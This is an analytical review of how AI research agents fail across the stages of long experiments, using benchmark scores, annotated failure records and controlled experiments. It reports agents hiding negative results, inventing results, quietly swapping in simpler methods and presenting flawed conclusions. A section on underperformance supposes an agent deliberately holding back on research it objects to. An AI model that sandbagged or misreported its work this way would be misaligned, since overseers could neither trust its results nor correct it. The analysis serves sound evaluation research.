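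The 0.5% success rate is good evidence that these agents almost never completed a whole experiment, but poor evidence of how their failures were related. Multiplying o3-mini's four scores gives 0.12%, or about half a task out of 420, compared with two actual successes. This difference is weak evidence of positive dependence between stages, because even if the scores were true success rates and the stages were independent, two or more successes would occur about 9% of the time. Two of the four scores are also averages of partial credit, so the chance of getting those stages entirely right is unknown.

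Another chart in the paper adds one requirement at a time. The average score is 20.6% when the only requirement is that the agent didn't cheat, 3.7% when the design and conclusion must also be right, 0.4% when the implementation must be right too, and 0.2% when the code must also run. The size of each drop depends on the order in which the requirements are added, and almost no successes remain by the time execution is added. The small final drop therefore doesn't show that execution is the easiest part.

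The ICLR version of the paper by Kon, Ding and colleagues (2026) still gives 0.5% in the abstract. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) has since adapted the tasks for simulated researchers, but it scores only the design, so it gives no newer figure for the whole experiment.

### What score tables cannot separate

Of these three benchmarks, ARE-bench provides the best evidence of positive dependence, but many combinations of causes would produce the same table. Some tasks may be harder in every respect. An agent may overlook an earlier decision and violate it everywhere, or a bad design may lead to bad code. One judge model scored nearly all the runs, and it may be more lenient toward some deliveries than others. When two other judges scored a subset of the runs, they disagreed on 7% of the items, and the same judge was stricter in nine out of ten disagreements.

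The variation between rounds gives weak evidence of how much task difficulty contributes. If a model had the same chance of success on every task, its overall rate would vary by chance between rounds of 75 tasks with a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points. Large differences in difficulty would reduce this variation, because tasks that the model always passes or always fails add nothing to it. Averaged over the seven models, the published variance between rounds is about two-thirds of what equal difficulty predicts, which suggests that differences between tasks account for about a third of the variation in results. If the same share applied to each kind of requirement, task differences could produce a phi coefficient of at most about 0.34. The coefficients for GPT-6.1-Sol are 0.42 to 0.60, so something else would have to explain the remainder. But with only three rounds per model, the share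 could be anywhere from zero to about two-thirds.

The ARE-bench release may already contain the data to settle the question. It stores a scored record for every task and run, so an analyst could compare correctness in one run with completeness in another run of the same task, and then with completeness in the same run. Imaging-101 would need a new measurement, because its end-to-end test scores only the final image. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out intermediate checks to avoid restricting how the agent solves the problem, but experts could still grade the plan and functions an agent produces during an end-to-end run, without showing it the grades. EXP-Bench would need a pass mark for design and implementation, applied to the same tasks as the check that the code runs.

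## What annotated records of failed runs show

Score tables show where runs fail, while annotated records are an attempt to explain why. To make one, people or judge models read everything an agent did in a run and label each mistake by type. If one weakness makes several stages fail, the labels might reveal it. Researchers often suspect a misunderstood goal, weak debugging or lost context. The records contain clear examples of each, but little evidence of how often any of them makes several stages of the same run fail.

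### AutoResearchEval: 800 labelled runs

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoResearchEval, a set of tasks built from 100 published papers in seven scientific fields. In most tasks, the agent receives a description of what researchers believed before the paper and what remained unexplained, but not the paper's method or results. Eight agent systems attempted every task once, for a total of 800 runs. Each run required six stages: ideation, retrieval of earlier work, execution, analysis, writing and a review of the agent's own report. The average run had 92 steps.

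Experts read the agents' complete runs, wrote down the failures they saw and sorted them into 45 patterns. Each pattern is classified by the stage where the failure appears and by its root cause, which has four categories. Thirty-seven patterns belong to a single stage and eight span several.

| Root cause | Typical failure | Patterns | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity and alignment | The agent reaches a result by an unsound route or hides a negative one | 13 | 33.5% |
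| Grounding and faithfulness | A claim doesn't match the agent's own code, data or sources | 12 | 31.0% |
| Cognitive depth and adaptability | The agent searches too little or doesn't change a failing plan | 13 | 27.6% |
| Engineering robustness | The program crashes, or the output file is broken | 7 | 7.9% |

A judge model, Claude Opus 5, then read the code, logs, data and report of every run and wrote an analysis. A second pass turned the analyses into 12,712 labels, about 16 per run. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge agreed with the experts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

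In the most common pattern, seen in 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent found a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and reported the conclusion anyway. For example, one agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs with a neural network that had barely learned anything. The agent called the main finding "uninterpretable" in its review, but opened its abstract with the simple model's 22.4% advantage.

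The set-up probably raised this figure. Fei and colleagues told the agents to reread the finished report as a sceptical reviewer, name the weakest point in the argument and say what evidence would change the verdict. They asked for a hedged conclusion if the evidence was weak, but didn't tell the agents to fix the flaws they found. They told the judge to treat naming a flaw without correcting it as a failure, so an agent that followed the review instructions and then stopped could easily receive the label. The pattern also belongs to the cognitive-depth group, whose labels Fei and colleagues treat as less reliable because they depend on a judgment about the agent's reasoning.

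The 7.9% for engineering faults is a share of labels, not of runs. About 26% of runs had a crash, a numerical problem or a result that nobody could reproduce, and 25% had broken or missing output files. Depending on how much the seven engineering patterns overlap, anywhere from 26% to 100% of runs could have had at least one of them. A single engineering fault can also ruin an otherwise good run. Gemini 3.5 Flash did competent work on a chemistry task but left two pairs of brackets out of its results file, so the grading program couldn't read the file and scored the run zero.

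### The claim of one missing ability

Fei and colleagues trace the three larger root causes, which account for 92.1% of the labels, to one missing ability, which they call a metacognitive loop. An agent with this ability would compare its output with the evidence, revise it if the two disagreed, and question whether its method was sound. If they are right, the lack of this ability is a shared cause of failures at every stage, and multiplying the stage success rates would greatly underestimate the end-to-end success rate.

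Failures with a shared cause should occur in the same runs more often than chance would predict. The root-cause labels don't test this, because Fei and colleagues assigned each pattern to a root cause by judging what kind of failure it was, and they don't report which patterns occur together. The totals for single patterns don't show it either. The judge found uncorrected flaws in 660 runs, and contrary evidence that the agent noted and then ignored in 486. If the two were independent, about 401 runs would have both. The totals allow any number from 346 to 486, so the phi coefficient could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.57.

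There are so many labels that finding that a run failed at several stages is also uninformative. The last column of this table, computed from the published totals, shows how many runs would have at least one label at each stage if all the patterns occurred independently.

| Stage | Patterns | Labels | Runs with at least one label under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 6 | 1,600 | 94% |
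| Retrieval | 6 | 1,261 | 86% |
| Execution | 8 | 1,788 | 96% |
| Analysis | 7 | 2,697 | 99% |
| Writing | 4 | 1,919 | 98% |
| Review | 6 | 1,791 | 98% |

Multiplying the values in the last column gives 75%, so three-quarters of the runs would have a failure at all six stages even if failures at different stages were independent.

The judging procedure increases the overlap further. An automatic checker normally rejected the judge's analysis unless it listed at least three problems for each of ideation, analysis, writing and review, four for retrieval and ten for execution. After a rejection, the judge had to find at least five more problems than before. Some of these problems received no label in the second pass, but a run with one bad stage and five good ones would still tend to receive labels at all six. The same judge also assessed every stage, so a halo effect is possible.

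One flaw can also receive several labels. In the heating and cooling example, the broken neural network could be labeled ignored evidence at the analysis stage, an exaggerated claim at the writing stage and an uncorrected flaw at the review stage.

Fei and colleagues attribute the weakness to the models rather than the scaffolds that run them, because the same patterns recur in all eight systems. But six of the eight used the same scaffold, Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one scaffold. All eight also had the same tasks and judge. The shared scaffold, tasks or judge could each produce a common pattern.

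Conclusions that didn't follow from the method occurred in 72% to 81% of each system's runs, while invented results occurred in 3% of runs for the two Claude models and 36% for Qwen3.7-Max. The rate of invented results varied much more between systems, which suggests that these failures have more than one cause.

Systems with more labels at one stage tend to have more at the others. Across the eight systems, all 15 correlations between the label totals of two stages are positive, averaging about 0.5. This is consistent with some models being generally weaker than others. But eight systems is a small sample, and a correlation across models doesn't show that a single model's failures at different stages occur in the same runs.

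The claim is also hard to refute, because any mistake that reaches the final report is by definition one the agent didn't catch and correct. It would be testable if it predicted which failures occur together. Fei and colleagues have released the runs and labels, so an analyst could check whether agents that leave flaws uncorrected also tend to stick with a bad first hypothesis. Comparing one system's ideation with another system's analysis on the same task would show how much of the correlation between failures comes from the task. Distinguishing a bad run from a model's weakness on a particular task would require repeated runs.

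### First mistakes and what follows them

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) records the order of mistakes within a run, which AutoResearchEval's totals leave out. Most of its 2,518 runs are not research. TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, accounts for 1,851 of them, and SWE-bench, in which agents fix faults in real software, accounts for 565. Only 102 come from BixBench, a set of data analysis tasks in biology.

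Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any path to a solution. Every step in the software and command-line runs is also labeled correct or incorrect.

After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs. Rahman and colleagues call this finding directional because it comes from a smaller sample than their other results. The rate also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Agents solved 72% of the software tasks after a mistake but only 19% of the command-line tasks, which made up most of the collection. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback: software agents can use tests to detect a mistake and confirm the repair, while command-line tasks often provide neither kind of feedback. Assuming that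 every failed step ends the run would therefore be far too pessimistic for software repair, and less so for work without tests.

Mistakes came in clusters. In the software runs, 3.0% of the steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of the steps after a wrong one. In the command-line runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A step was therefore 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a mistake as after a correct step.

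Inherited errors would produce this pattern. If an agent deletes a file by mistake, the next command that needs the file fails too. But the pattern could also appear if no step affected the next. Suppose that in 8% of runs the agent misunderstands the task so badly that each step has a 50% chance of being wrong, and that in the other 92% each step has a 1% chance. A wrong step is then a strong sign that the run is one of the bad ones, so the step after it is wrong 41% of the time. The step after a correct one is wrong 3% of the time. Both rates are almost exactly those in the software runs.

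The two explanations predict different error rates for steps further after a mistake. If each mistake affects only the next step, the rates from the software runs imply that a step three places after a mistake would be wrong about 10% of the time, and one five places after it about 5%. If a shared cause affects the whole run, the rate stays at about 41% at any distance. Rahman and colleagues have released full step labels for most of the 1,423 runs in their benchmark, TRAVERSE, so an analyst could check which prediction fits better. The result will probably fall between the two, since a deleted file can cause trouble for a long time and an agent can correct a misunderstanding halfway through.

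This matters for research because a stage usually consists of many steps. If a mistake's influence fades after five steps, a mistake in the design of an experiment would rarely affect the analysis, unless it survived in a file that the agent used later. A misunderstanding that lasted the whole run would affect every stage.

Judge models also classified each of the 6,967 mistakes in the software and command-line runs as a fresh error or a consequence of an earlier one. Fresh errors fell from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Some of this fall is automatic, because later mistakes have more earlier mistakes that could have caused them. Two judge models agreed only moderately on the classification (kappa 0.64).

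The same labels show that failures often appear somewhere other than where they start. Only 35% of the largest family of mistakes, which included invalid and repeated commands, were new errors rather than effects of earlier ones, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes. Counting failures by where they appeared would suggest that the agent was bad at running commands, although the cause was often a false belief from several steps earlier.

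Rahman and colleagues describe a failure signature with three parts. After its first mistake, an agent failed to complete the task in 69.5% of runs, never noticed the mistake in 38.5% and carried on regardless in 72.6%. If the three were independent, they would occur together in about 19% of runs, but they did so in only 13.7%. They therefore do not share a single cause that is present in some runs and absent in others. Differences between the domains probably explain much of the gap, because software agents often missed their mistakes but completed the task, while command-line agents usually noticed theirs and failed anyway.

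About 43% of the failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single decisive mistake, and the figures on first mistakes exclude them. Such a run could result from several unrelated weak decisions or from one cause present from the start.

### When failures at several stages are no more than chance

*The Collaboration Tax* includes the complete distribution, which makes the overlap between stages easier to analyse. In its experiments, two language models each received half of a puzzle and had to solve it by exchanging messages. A judge model checked each failed attempt for failures at four stages of the conversation, from making unfounded claims to accepting an answer without recomputing it.

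At least two of the four stages failed in 67% of the failed attempts. That is less than the 76% expected if the stages failed independently, each at the average rate of about 55%. The evidence of dependence is instead at the two ends of the distribution, among attempts with the fewest and the most failed stages.

| Stages that failed | Observed | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.8% | 4% |
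| 1 | 20.2% | 20% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 37% |
| 3 | 22.7% | 30% |
| 4 | 21.8% | 9% |

Attempts that failed at all four stages were more than twice as common as expected if the stages failed independently, and so were attempts that failed at none of them. Selecting only failed attempts tends to hide positive dependence, so the real dependence may be stronger. Some of the dependence must come from pooling eleven models of very different ability, since the weaker ones would fail at most stages and the stronger ones at few.

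Stages that fail together may still need different remedies. Failures in the last two stages, combining the two halves of the puzzle and rechecking the answer, overlapped more than those in any other two stages. Adding instructions aimed at all four stages recovered about 27% of the performance that the models lost by working in pairs on spatial puzzles. The recovery was 30% without the instruction about combining information, but only 2% without the one about rechecking. The margins of error are 10 to 13 points, but the difference suggests that the two stages don't fail for exactly the same reason.

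### Misunderstanding the goal

An agent that misunderstands its goal should produce a design, code and analysis that are all wrong in the same way and consistent with each other. Explaining the goal more clearly should fix all three at once. A record of a single run can show this pattern, but not whether a clearer explanation would fix it.

Failures that look like a misunderstood goal are very common in AutoResearchEval. In 68% of runs the agent chose a measure that didn't match the research question, and in 52.5% it ran an experiment that didn't test its own hypothesis. One task came from a medical study whose main result was a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an event happens in two groups. Calculating it requires data on when each patient had the event. Gemini 3.5 Flash generated data that recorded only whether each patient developed heart disease, so no later analysis of those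 data could have produced a hazard ratio. It then trained and compared several classifiers.

Fei and colleagues had withheld the study's method and results, including the hazard ratio, so the agent may not have misread anything. On another task, the hidden target was a prediction error, but Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 both studied what stops small firms from adopting new technology, and neither calculated a prediction error. When two models from different companies make the same substitution, the wording of the task is a likely reason. If so, the failures would still be correlated across stages, but the task would be the cause, and a better model might not remove the correlation.

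The labels may also understate how much a wrong goal affects later stages. The judge described Claude Sonnet 5's work on this task as sound execution aimed at the wrong measure. Its code and analysis would pass if graded against the agent's own plan but fail if graded against the research question. The measured correlation between stages therefore depends on the grader's standard, as it does for the earlier decisions that agents overlooked in ARE-bench.

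Agents that understood the goal at first seldom drifted from it. The judge found gradual drift in only 7.8% of runs, and Fei and colleagues remark that most agents with the wrong aim had it from the start. In one run that did drift, Qwen3.7-Max had a usable result about the use of AI in archives but decided that its measure was flawed. It kept rebuilding the simulation until the run ended with nothing to deliver.

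An agent can also end up running the wrong experiment by abandoning instructions it understood. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts to have AI agents take a machine learning idea all the way to a finished paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the planning and evaluation, and Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted. In one failed attempt, the agent was supposed to combine a learned model of an environment with a particular planning method. After 1% of the training steps it was running into time limits, so it replaced the method with a simpler one. The agent had evidently understood the instructions, but its results no longer tested the original idea, so a grader who saw only the final analysis might have concluded that it had misunderstood the goal.

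The labels can also make one misunderstanding look like two. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of agents on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks into seven categories, and allowed a run to have several. One of their examples of a misread instruction is a robot that had to put a block in a bowl of a different colour and chose one of the same colour. In their almost identical example of a false assumption, a robot assumes the colours should match. If the same run received both labels, that would not show that two things had gone wrong.

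### Weak debugging

Weak debugging would be a shared cause if an agent failed at coding, execution and analysis because it couldn't trace bad results to their source. But an unfixed bug also becomes an inherited error in later stages. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by giving the agent suspicious results from somebody else's program and checking whether it notices the problem.

In 52% of the AutoResearchEval runs, the agent presented a bug, an artifact or noise as a finding. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rebuilt a method for estimating the time of day from biological data, but its version gave the same answer for every sample and was right 16.7% of the time, the same as guessing. The agent concluded that the original method relied on subtle features of real biological data. MiniMax-M3 made a tenfold unit error in a battery model and reported that one kind of wear was almost undetectable,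 although the paper it was following had detected it. In both runs a coding mistake led to a false conclusion, but the agent also failed in its analysis, because the results should have alerted it to a problem.

An incomplete repair can be harder to notice. While calculating the accuracy of a weather forecast, Qwen3.7-Max got an error message and corrected only half of a formula. The program then ran normally but made every forecast error about 1.4 times too large. The comparison between two forecasting systems was still right, so the agent had no reason to suspect a problem during its review. Fei and colleagues' judge found errors that spread in this way in about 24% of runs.

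Trehan and Chopra saw their agents simplify programs instead of repairing them. Claude Code sometimes treated a long training run as an error and replaced it with something quicker. In another attempt, one mistake in a baseline, the existing method used for comparison, led to a series of simplifications. When a program failed, the agent often blamed the software libraries and went back to versions from its training data, despite instructions to use newer ones.

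The same problem appeared at the evaluation stage. Agents declared a hypothesis confirmed when the program had received only a placeholder signal, and went on to test an idea against a baseline that performed 95% below its published level. Trehan and Chopra traced the unjustified optimism partly to an evaluation agent that read summaries written during execution instead of the raw logs. The evaluator was a Gemini model reading summaries written by Claude, so its error was at least partly inherited. But it also accepted the results without question, much as the other agent had accepted its own code, which would fit a weakness that the two models share. Four attempts with one implementation run each can't show whether the inherited error or a shared weakness mattered more. The models also date from 2025.

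Across the eight systems in AutoResearchEval, the share of runs with crashes or numerical problems correlated at about 0.9 with the share that delivered broken or missing files. Qwen3.7-Max had the highest share of both and Claude Opus 4.8 the lowest. Some models are evidently better at practical engineering than others, but these figures are again averages for whole models.

Debugging also depends on what the agent can see. Rahman and colleagues found that when nothing was visibly broken, an agent noticed its first mistake in only about one in seven runs. Error messages are common when an agent runs a program and rare when it interprets a graph, so an agent could repair most of its coding mistakes and miss most of its analysis mistakes. Someone who saw separate benchmark scores for coding and analysis might then conclude that the two skills are unrelated.

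### Losing track of long context

Lost context should cause mistakes that contradict information the agent had earlier in the same run. These mistakes should become more frequent as the run gets longer, and giving the agent the missing information again should prevent them.

Trehan and Chopra provide the clearest examples of this cause at more than one stage. While writing code, their agent set its own training parameters instead of looking up the planned ones, and it called functions from earlier in the project with the wrong inputs. While writing the paper, it relied on recent files without rereading the original idea, and the draft read like a list of experiments with no reason for doing them. Trehan and Chopra used the same remedies for both stages, a permanent settings file and a log at the end of each session. They found that these helped, although the growing number of files became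 a problem too. They didn't compare runs with and without the remedies.

Trehan and Chopra list memory and context among the main problems in the attempt that produced the accepted paper. A shared cause can therefore affect several stages of a project that still succeeds, especially if people help. Trehan and Chopra edited the paper with Claude Code, and a person had to point out faulty output that the evaluation agent had missed.

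AutoResearchEval can't show how common lost context is, because none of its 45 patterns is about memory, though lost context could be a cause of several of them. In 72% of runs the code differed from the method the agent said it was using, and in 60.5% the report contained claims that couldn't be traced to the code or logs. The agent may have forgotten the original plan, but it may also have taken a deliberate shortcut, or written the report from the plan and never updated it. An annotator could check whether the relevant file was still in the agent's context when it made the mistake.

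Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthened tasks in a controlled way and collected more than 3,100 runs. As tasks got longer, planning errors and memory problems, such as forgetting a constraint, made up most of the failures. They argue that a planning error may come from a forgotten constraint, in which case better planning skills wouldn't help but an explicit list of constraints might. This shared cause is plausible, but a growing share of memory failures among failed runs doesn't show that memory failures caused planning errors in the same runs.

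Rahman and colleagues' data offer some support. About 74% of the memory mistakes in their software and command-line runs were fresh errors, so memory mistakes more often started a chain of errors than resulted from one. Their runs averaged about 30 steps, a third as long as those in AutoResearchEval, so the problem may show up less in them than it would in a research project.

### Underperformance without lack of skill

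These three weaknesses limit what an agent can do, but an agent could also fail at several stages because it is not trying to succeed. Trehan and Chopra mention work at Anthropic on one form of this risk, in which agents deliberately hold back when they give feedback to other automated researchers. None of the records above measures such behaviour. To see how it would affect a forecast, suppose an agent objects to one kind of research. On a set of coding tasks, it completes 40% of the graded items when the instructions present the tasks as ordinary work, and 30% when they present the same tasks as part of that research.

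Because the tasks are the same under both descriptions, a difference in difficulty or skill is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

Reluctance of this kind could affect any stage. An agent might design a weak experiment, give up on a bug it could have fixed, and then report that the method doesn't work. An annotator would probably label these as poor planning, weak debugging and an unsupported conclusion. It is hard to tell from such labels whether an agent was unable to do something or unwilling.

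The two averages don't show how the effect is spread over runs, which determines how much it matters for a forecast. The agent could have completed nothing in a quarter of the runs and worked normally in the others. Failures at all stages would then be concentrated in those runs, and the stages would be strongly correlated. If the agent instead worked slightly less well in every run, the gap between the averages would be the same, but the effect would add little or no correlation between the stages.

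In either case, a forecast based on the agent's scores on ordinary coding tasks would be too high for research that the agent objects to. Multiplying the scores would repeat the error at every stage, because each score would come from work that the agent did not object to.

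## Controlled experiments on inherited errors and shared models

Inherited errors, shared causes and difficult tasks can produce the same pattern in records of failed runs. Even the clusters of wrong steps that Rahman and colleagues found have more than one possible explanation.

An experimenter can separate these explanations by deliberately changing one possible cause. Suppose an agent's analysis improves when the experimenter replaces its faulty design with a sound one. Neither task difficulty nor the agent's skill at analysis can explain the improvement, because the task and the agent are the same.

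Each kind of experiment holds different things fixed, and each may change something besides its target.

| Intervention | What stays fixed | What it is meant to remove | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a stage correct inputs | Task and model | Inherited errors | The agent's understanding of the goal |
| Use a different model at one of two stages | The mix of tasks and the other model | Weaknesses that two copies of a model share | The level of skill at that stage |
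| Correct one step of a saved run and continue | Task, model and everything before that step | The effects of one mistake | What the agent knows about the solution |

### The same project with and without correct inputs

In *ResearchFlow-Eval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out a research project based on a published paper about a program that decodes movement from electrical activity in the brain, even when the set of recorded neurons changes. The project has seven stages: reviewing the literature, choosing claims to establish, designing the method, planning the experiments, running them, analysing the results and writing the paper.

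In the end-to-end mode, an agent started from a short research brief and built each stage on its own earlier work. In the stagewise mode, it started each stage in a fresh workspace, with documents describing the paper's outputs from all earlier stages. Two judge models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored every run against 99 checklist items derived from the paper. Three agents each completed two runs in each mode, and the figures below average the two runs and two judges.

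| Agent | Execution, end-to-end | Execution, stagewise | Gain | Overall, end-to-end | Overall, stagewise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 40.5 | 60.0 | 19.5 | 45.0 | 66.3 | 21.3 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 52.5 | 83.9 | 31.4 | 57.2 | 73.9 | 16.7 |
| Kimi Code with K3 | 57.9 | 76.8 | 18.9 | 59.5 | 71.7 | 12.2 |

The scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit, so they are not success rates. The judges also gave a yes-or-no verdict on each of ten claims that the project had to establish. Across the three agents, both runs and both judges, 23 of 120 verdicts were yes in the end-to-end mode and 70 of 120 were yes in the stagewise mode.

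The overall gain was positive in every run under both judges, but it ranged from 5.0 to 33.4 points. The judges ranked the systems almost identically, though they could differ widely on a single stage. For one of Claude Code's stagewise analyses, Claude Opus 5 gave 77.5 points and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5.

### What the gain includes

Some of the gain must come from inherited errors. Jiang and colleagues tested the system AutoResearchClaw only in the end-to-end mode, and it broke down during the pipeline in both runs, once because of a missing software import and once because it misidentified a dataset. Both judges gave both runs zero for analysis and for writing.

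But besides correcting mistakes, the stagewise inputs gave agents the ten required claims and the criteria for meeting them. In the end-to-end mode, agents had to write their own claims without seeing those criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested its decoder with 70% of the neurons, while the hidden criterion required a test with 20%. It reported success on eight claims, and the original judge accepted three. The agent's experiment may have been reasonable, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their checklist may undervalue valid alternatives to the paper's design. Part of the gain from stagewise inputs therefore comes from telling the agent the judge's criteria.

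Working on one stage at a time may also help. The literature review can test this because it is the first stage, so the agent gets only the research brief in both modes. Codex still scored 13 points higher on it in the stagewise mode, which inherited errors can't explain. Claude Code gained 3 points and Kimi Code lost 4. In the first run, Codex also spent 1.2 hours on the project in the stagewise mode, compared with 0.3 hours end to end. Claude Code's gain in execution is harder to explain by extra effort, because its first stagewise run was shorter than its end-to-end run.

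The scoring rules also connect some stages, because an analysis of a claim could get at most three of four points if the experiment's result was negative or mixed, however well the agent interpreted it. Giving the agent the paper's mostly successful results removes that limit.

Correct inputs don't always help agents write the paper. Claude Code's average writing score was 53 end to end and 44 in the stagewise mode, and Kimi Code's fell from 51 to 48. Agents may find it easier to write about work they did themselves than about work they know only from a summary.

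### What correct inputs left unrepaired

With correct inputs, the three agents still fell 40, 16 and 23 points short of a perfect execution score. They may lack skill at running experiments. Errors can also spread within the execution stage. For example, the claim about losing neurons depends on a decoder that already works. Some criteria may have been impossible to meet with the available recordings. In the first run, none of the three agents showed that the full method beat every simplified version on all three subjects, although two completed the experiment.

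The rest could come from a weakness that affects several stages, such as stopping too early. In pilot runs, agents quit after using about 1% of their time, once their files had the required form. Jiang and colleagues then changed the instructions, but Codex still finished its first end-to-end run after 18 minutes, though it was allowed 72 hours. An agent with this habit would probably stop early even with correct inputs.

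Such a weakness would cause correlated failures across the stages only if it were worse in some runs or on some tasks than on others, and two runs per agent are too few to show whether it was.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second paper, about a small model for forecasting time series. In the first run under one judge, the stagewise mode raised the overall score by 9.0 points for Codex (now with GPT-5.6 Sol), 33.5 for Claude Code and 33.4 for Kimi Code. However, Codex established all 11 required claims end to end and only 9 in the stagewise mode. The direction of the overall gain looks fairly reliable for these agents, but two papers with two runs per system are not enough to estimate its usual size. The agents may also have seen the papers during training.

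*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) reports a similar result. When evaluators gave two agents correct results from all the earlier stages, both did substantially better on the final stage, a statistical comparison. Codex scored about as well as when it did the comparison as a separate task, so errors from earlier stages seem to explain its whole deficit. Claude Code remained below its separate-task score, which suggests that it also implemented the final stage less well in the full project.

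### Two copies of one model

Giving a stage correct inputs tests for inherited errors, but it doesn't show whether two stages fail together because the same model runs both. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this by changing the model. They registered their hypotheses and sample sizes before collecting the main results, then ran 18,000 short jobs in which one agent handed its work to another. The jobs came from retail and finance, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit, and code scored both agents.

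The first agent always used Mistral Small, a mid-sized open model. The second agent used Mistral Small, a smaller Mistral model, or Google's Gemma 3. Each condition had 6,000 jobs.

| Second agent | Share of jobs with any failure in which both failed | Odds ratio | Both passed | Product of the pass rates (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90.0% | 784 | 59.7% | 38.1% |
| Different model, same company | 73.6% | 131 | 48.1% | 29.9% |
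| Different model, different company | 79.4% | 107 | 58.3% | 39.2% |

With two copies of one model, the phi coefficient was 0.916. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the odds ratio by a factor of six or seven, and Bhardwaj and colleagues also found significant reductions in two other arrangements of agents. They had predicted that a model from another company would reduce the dependence further, but it didn't do so consistently, and they report the prediction as failed. They tried only one substitute of each kind, so the result is weak evidence about companies in general.

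Sharing a model changes the forecast much less than you might expect from the odds ratios. Multiplying the two pass rates gives a forecast that is 22 points too low when the agents share a model and 18 or 19 points too low when they don't. Most of the error would therefore remain if a developer used different models. The smaller model also failed more often than Mistral Small, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a weaker one.

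The internal control was a separate arrangement in which three agents did the same job without seeing each other's work. Only one agent ever changed models. The other two used Mistral Small in all three conditions, so the dependence between them should have stayed the same. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no significant difference in any of 15 comparisons. A change in the mix of jobs or in the provider's service during the experiment would probably have affected this pair too.

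The odds ratio for this pair was between about 160 and 205. Neither agent could pass a mistake to the other, so some jobs must have been much harder for this model than others. Bhardwaj and colleagues also made the model's answers less random, which probably made the two copies agree more often.

Inherited errors appear to have mattered a great deal when one agent handed work to another. The second of two Mistral agents failed 92% of the time if the first had failed and 1.4% of the time if the first had passed. In a secondary test, Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the first agent with Grok 4.5, which failed fewer than 2% of its jobs. The second agent, still Mistral Small, then failed 5.9% of the time, compared with 37% after a copy of itself. It may have done better because it inherited fewer errors, or because Grok's work already contained most of the answer.

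The dependence could be weaker or stronger in a research run than in these jobs, where each reply was limited to 160 tokens (roughly 120 words) and both agents needed to get the same few facts right. Designing an experiment and interpreting a graph have less in common, and an agent with hours to work can return to an earlier mistake, which could weaken the dependence. But a misunderstanding can damage more stages of a long project, which could strengthen it. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect the dependence to be positive in other kinds of work too, but make no claim about its size. They did not run their main experiment on leading models.

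### A million steps without an error

If copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, one remedy is to arrange the work so that a mistake is unlikely to spread or repeat. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Language models that try to write out a long solution in one go usually make a mistake within a few hundred moves.

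Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini for each move. Each call received the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned one move and the resulting position, which went to the next call. Adding disks barely changed the error rate per move, because no call had to process the earlier part of the solution.

They combined this with voting. For each move, the system kept asking for answers until one answer led every other by three votes. If each answer is correct with probability p, all the wrong answers agree, and the required lead is k, then the correct answer wins with probability

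1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle is about 99.9%. With only one answer per move, it would be practically zero. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

The formula assumes that different answers to the same move are independent. If the model gave the same wrong answer more than half the time at one position, collecting more votes would make the system more likely to choose it. Correlated errors at a single step are therefore more dangerous here than errors that cluster in neighbouring steps.

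To reduce correlated errors, Meyerson and colleagues discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or didn't follow the required format, because they had noticed that a confused model often wrote a long, circular argument or a badly formatted answer. They then counted the moves for which the first two answers were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced at most one or two such moves in the whole puzzle. There were many more when they accepted long answers and repaired faulty formatting, and fewer when they discarded those answers. Some correlated errors remained, and one move needed 18 votes.

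A separate check found no shared errors when the model answered the same 10,000 moves twice. At an error rate of around 1 in 1,000, each set of answers would contain only about ten errors, so the check could rule out a strong correlation but not a modest one.

Research is harder to divide in this way. The position of 20 disks fits in three short lists and contains everything needed for the next move. The state of a research project includes data, code, failed attempts and the reasons for earlier decisions, and an agent that sees only a short summary may lack something it needs. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Two agents that are both right will choose the same move in the puzzle, but in research they could propose different experiments that are equally sound.

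Exact agreement is rare on larger pieces of work. If a stage requires 200 decisions and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, only 13% of its attempts will be entirely correct. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost of their method grows exponentially with the number of steps in each piece.

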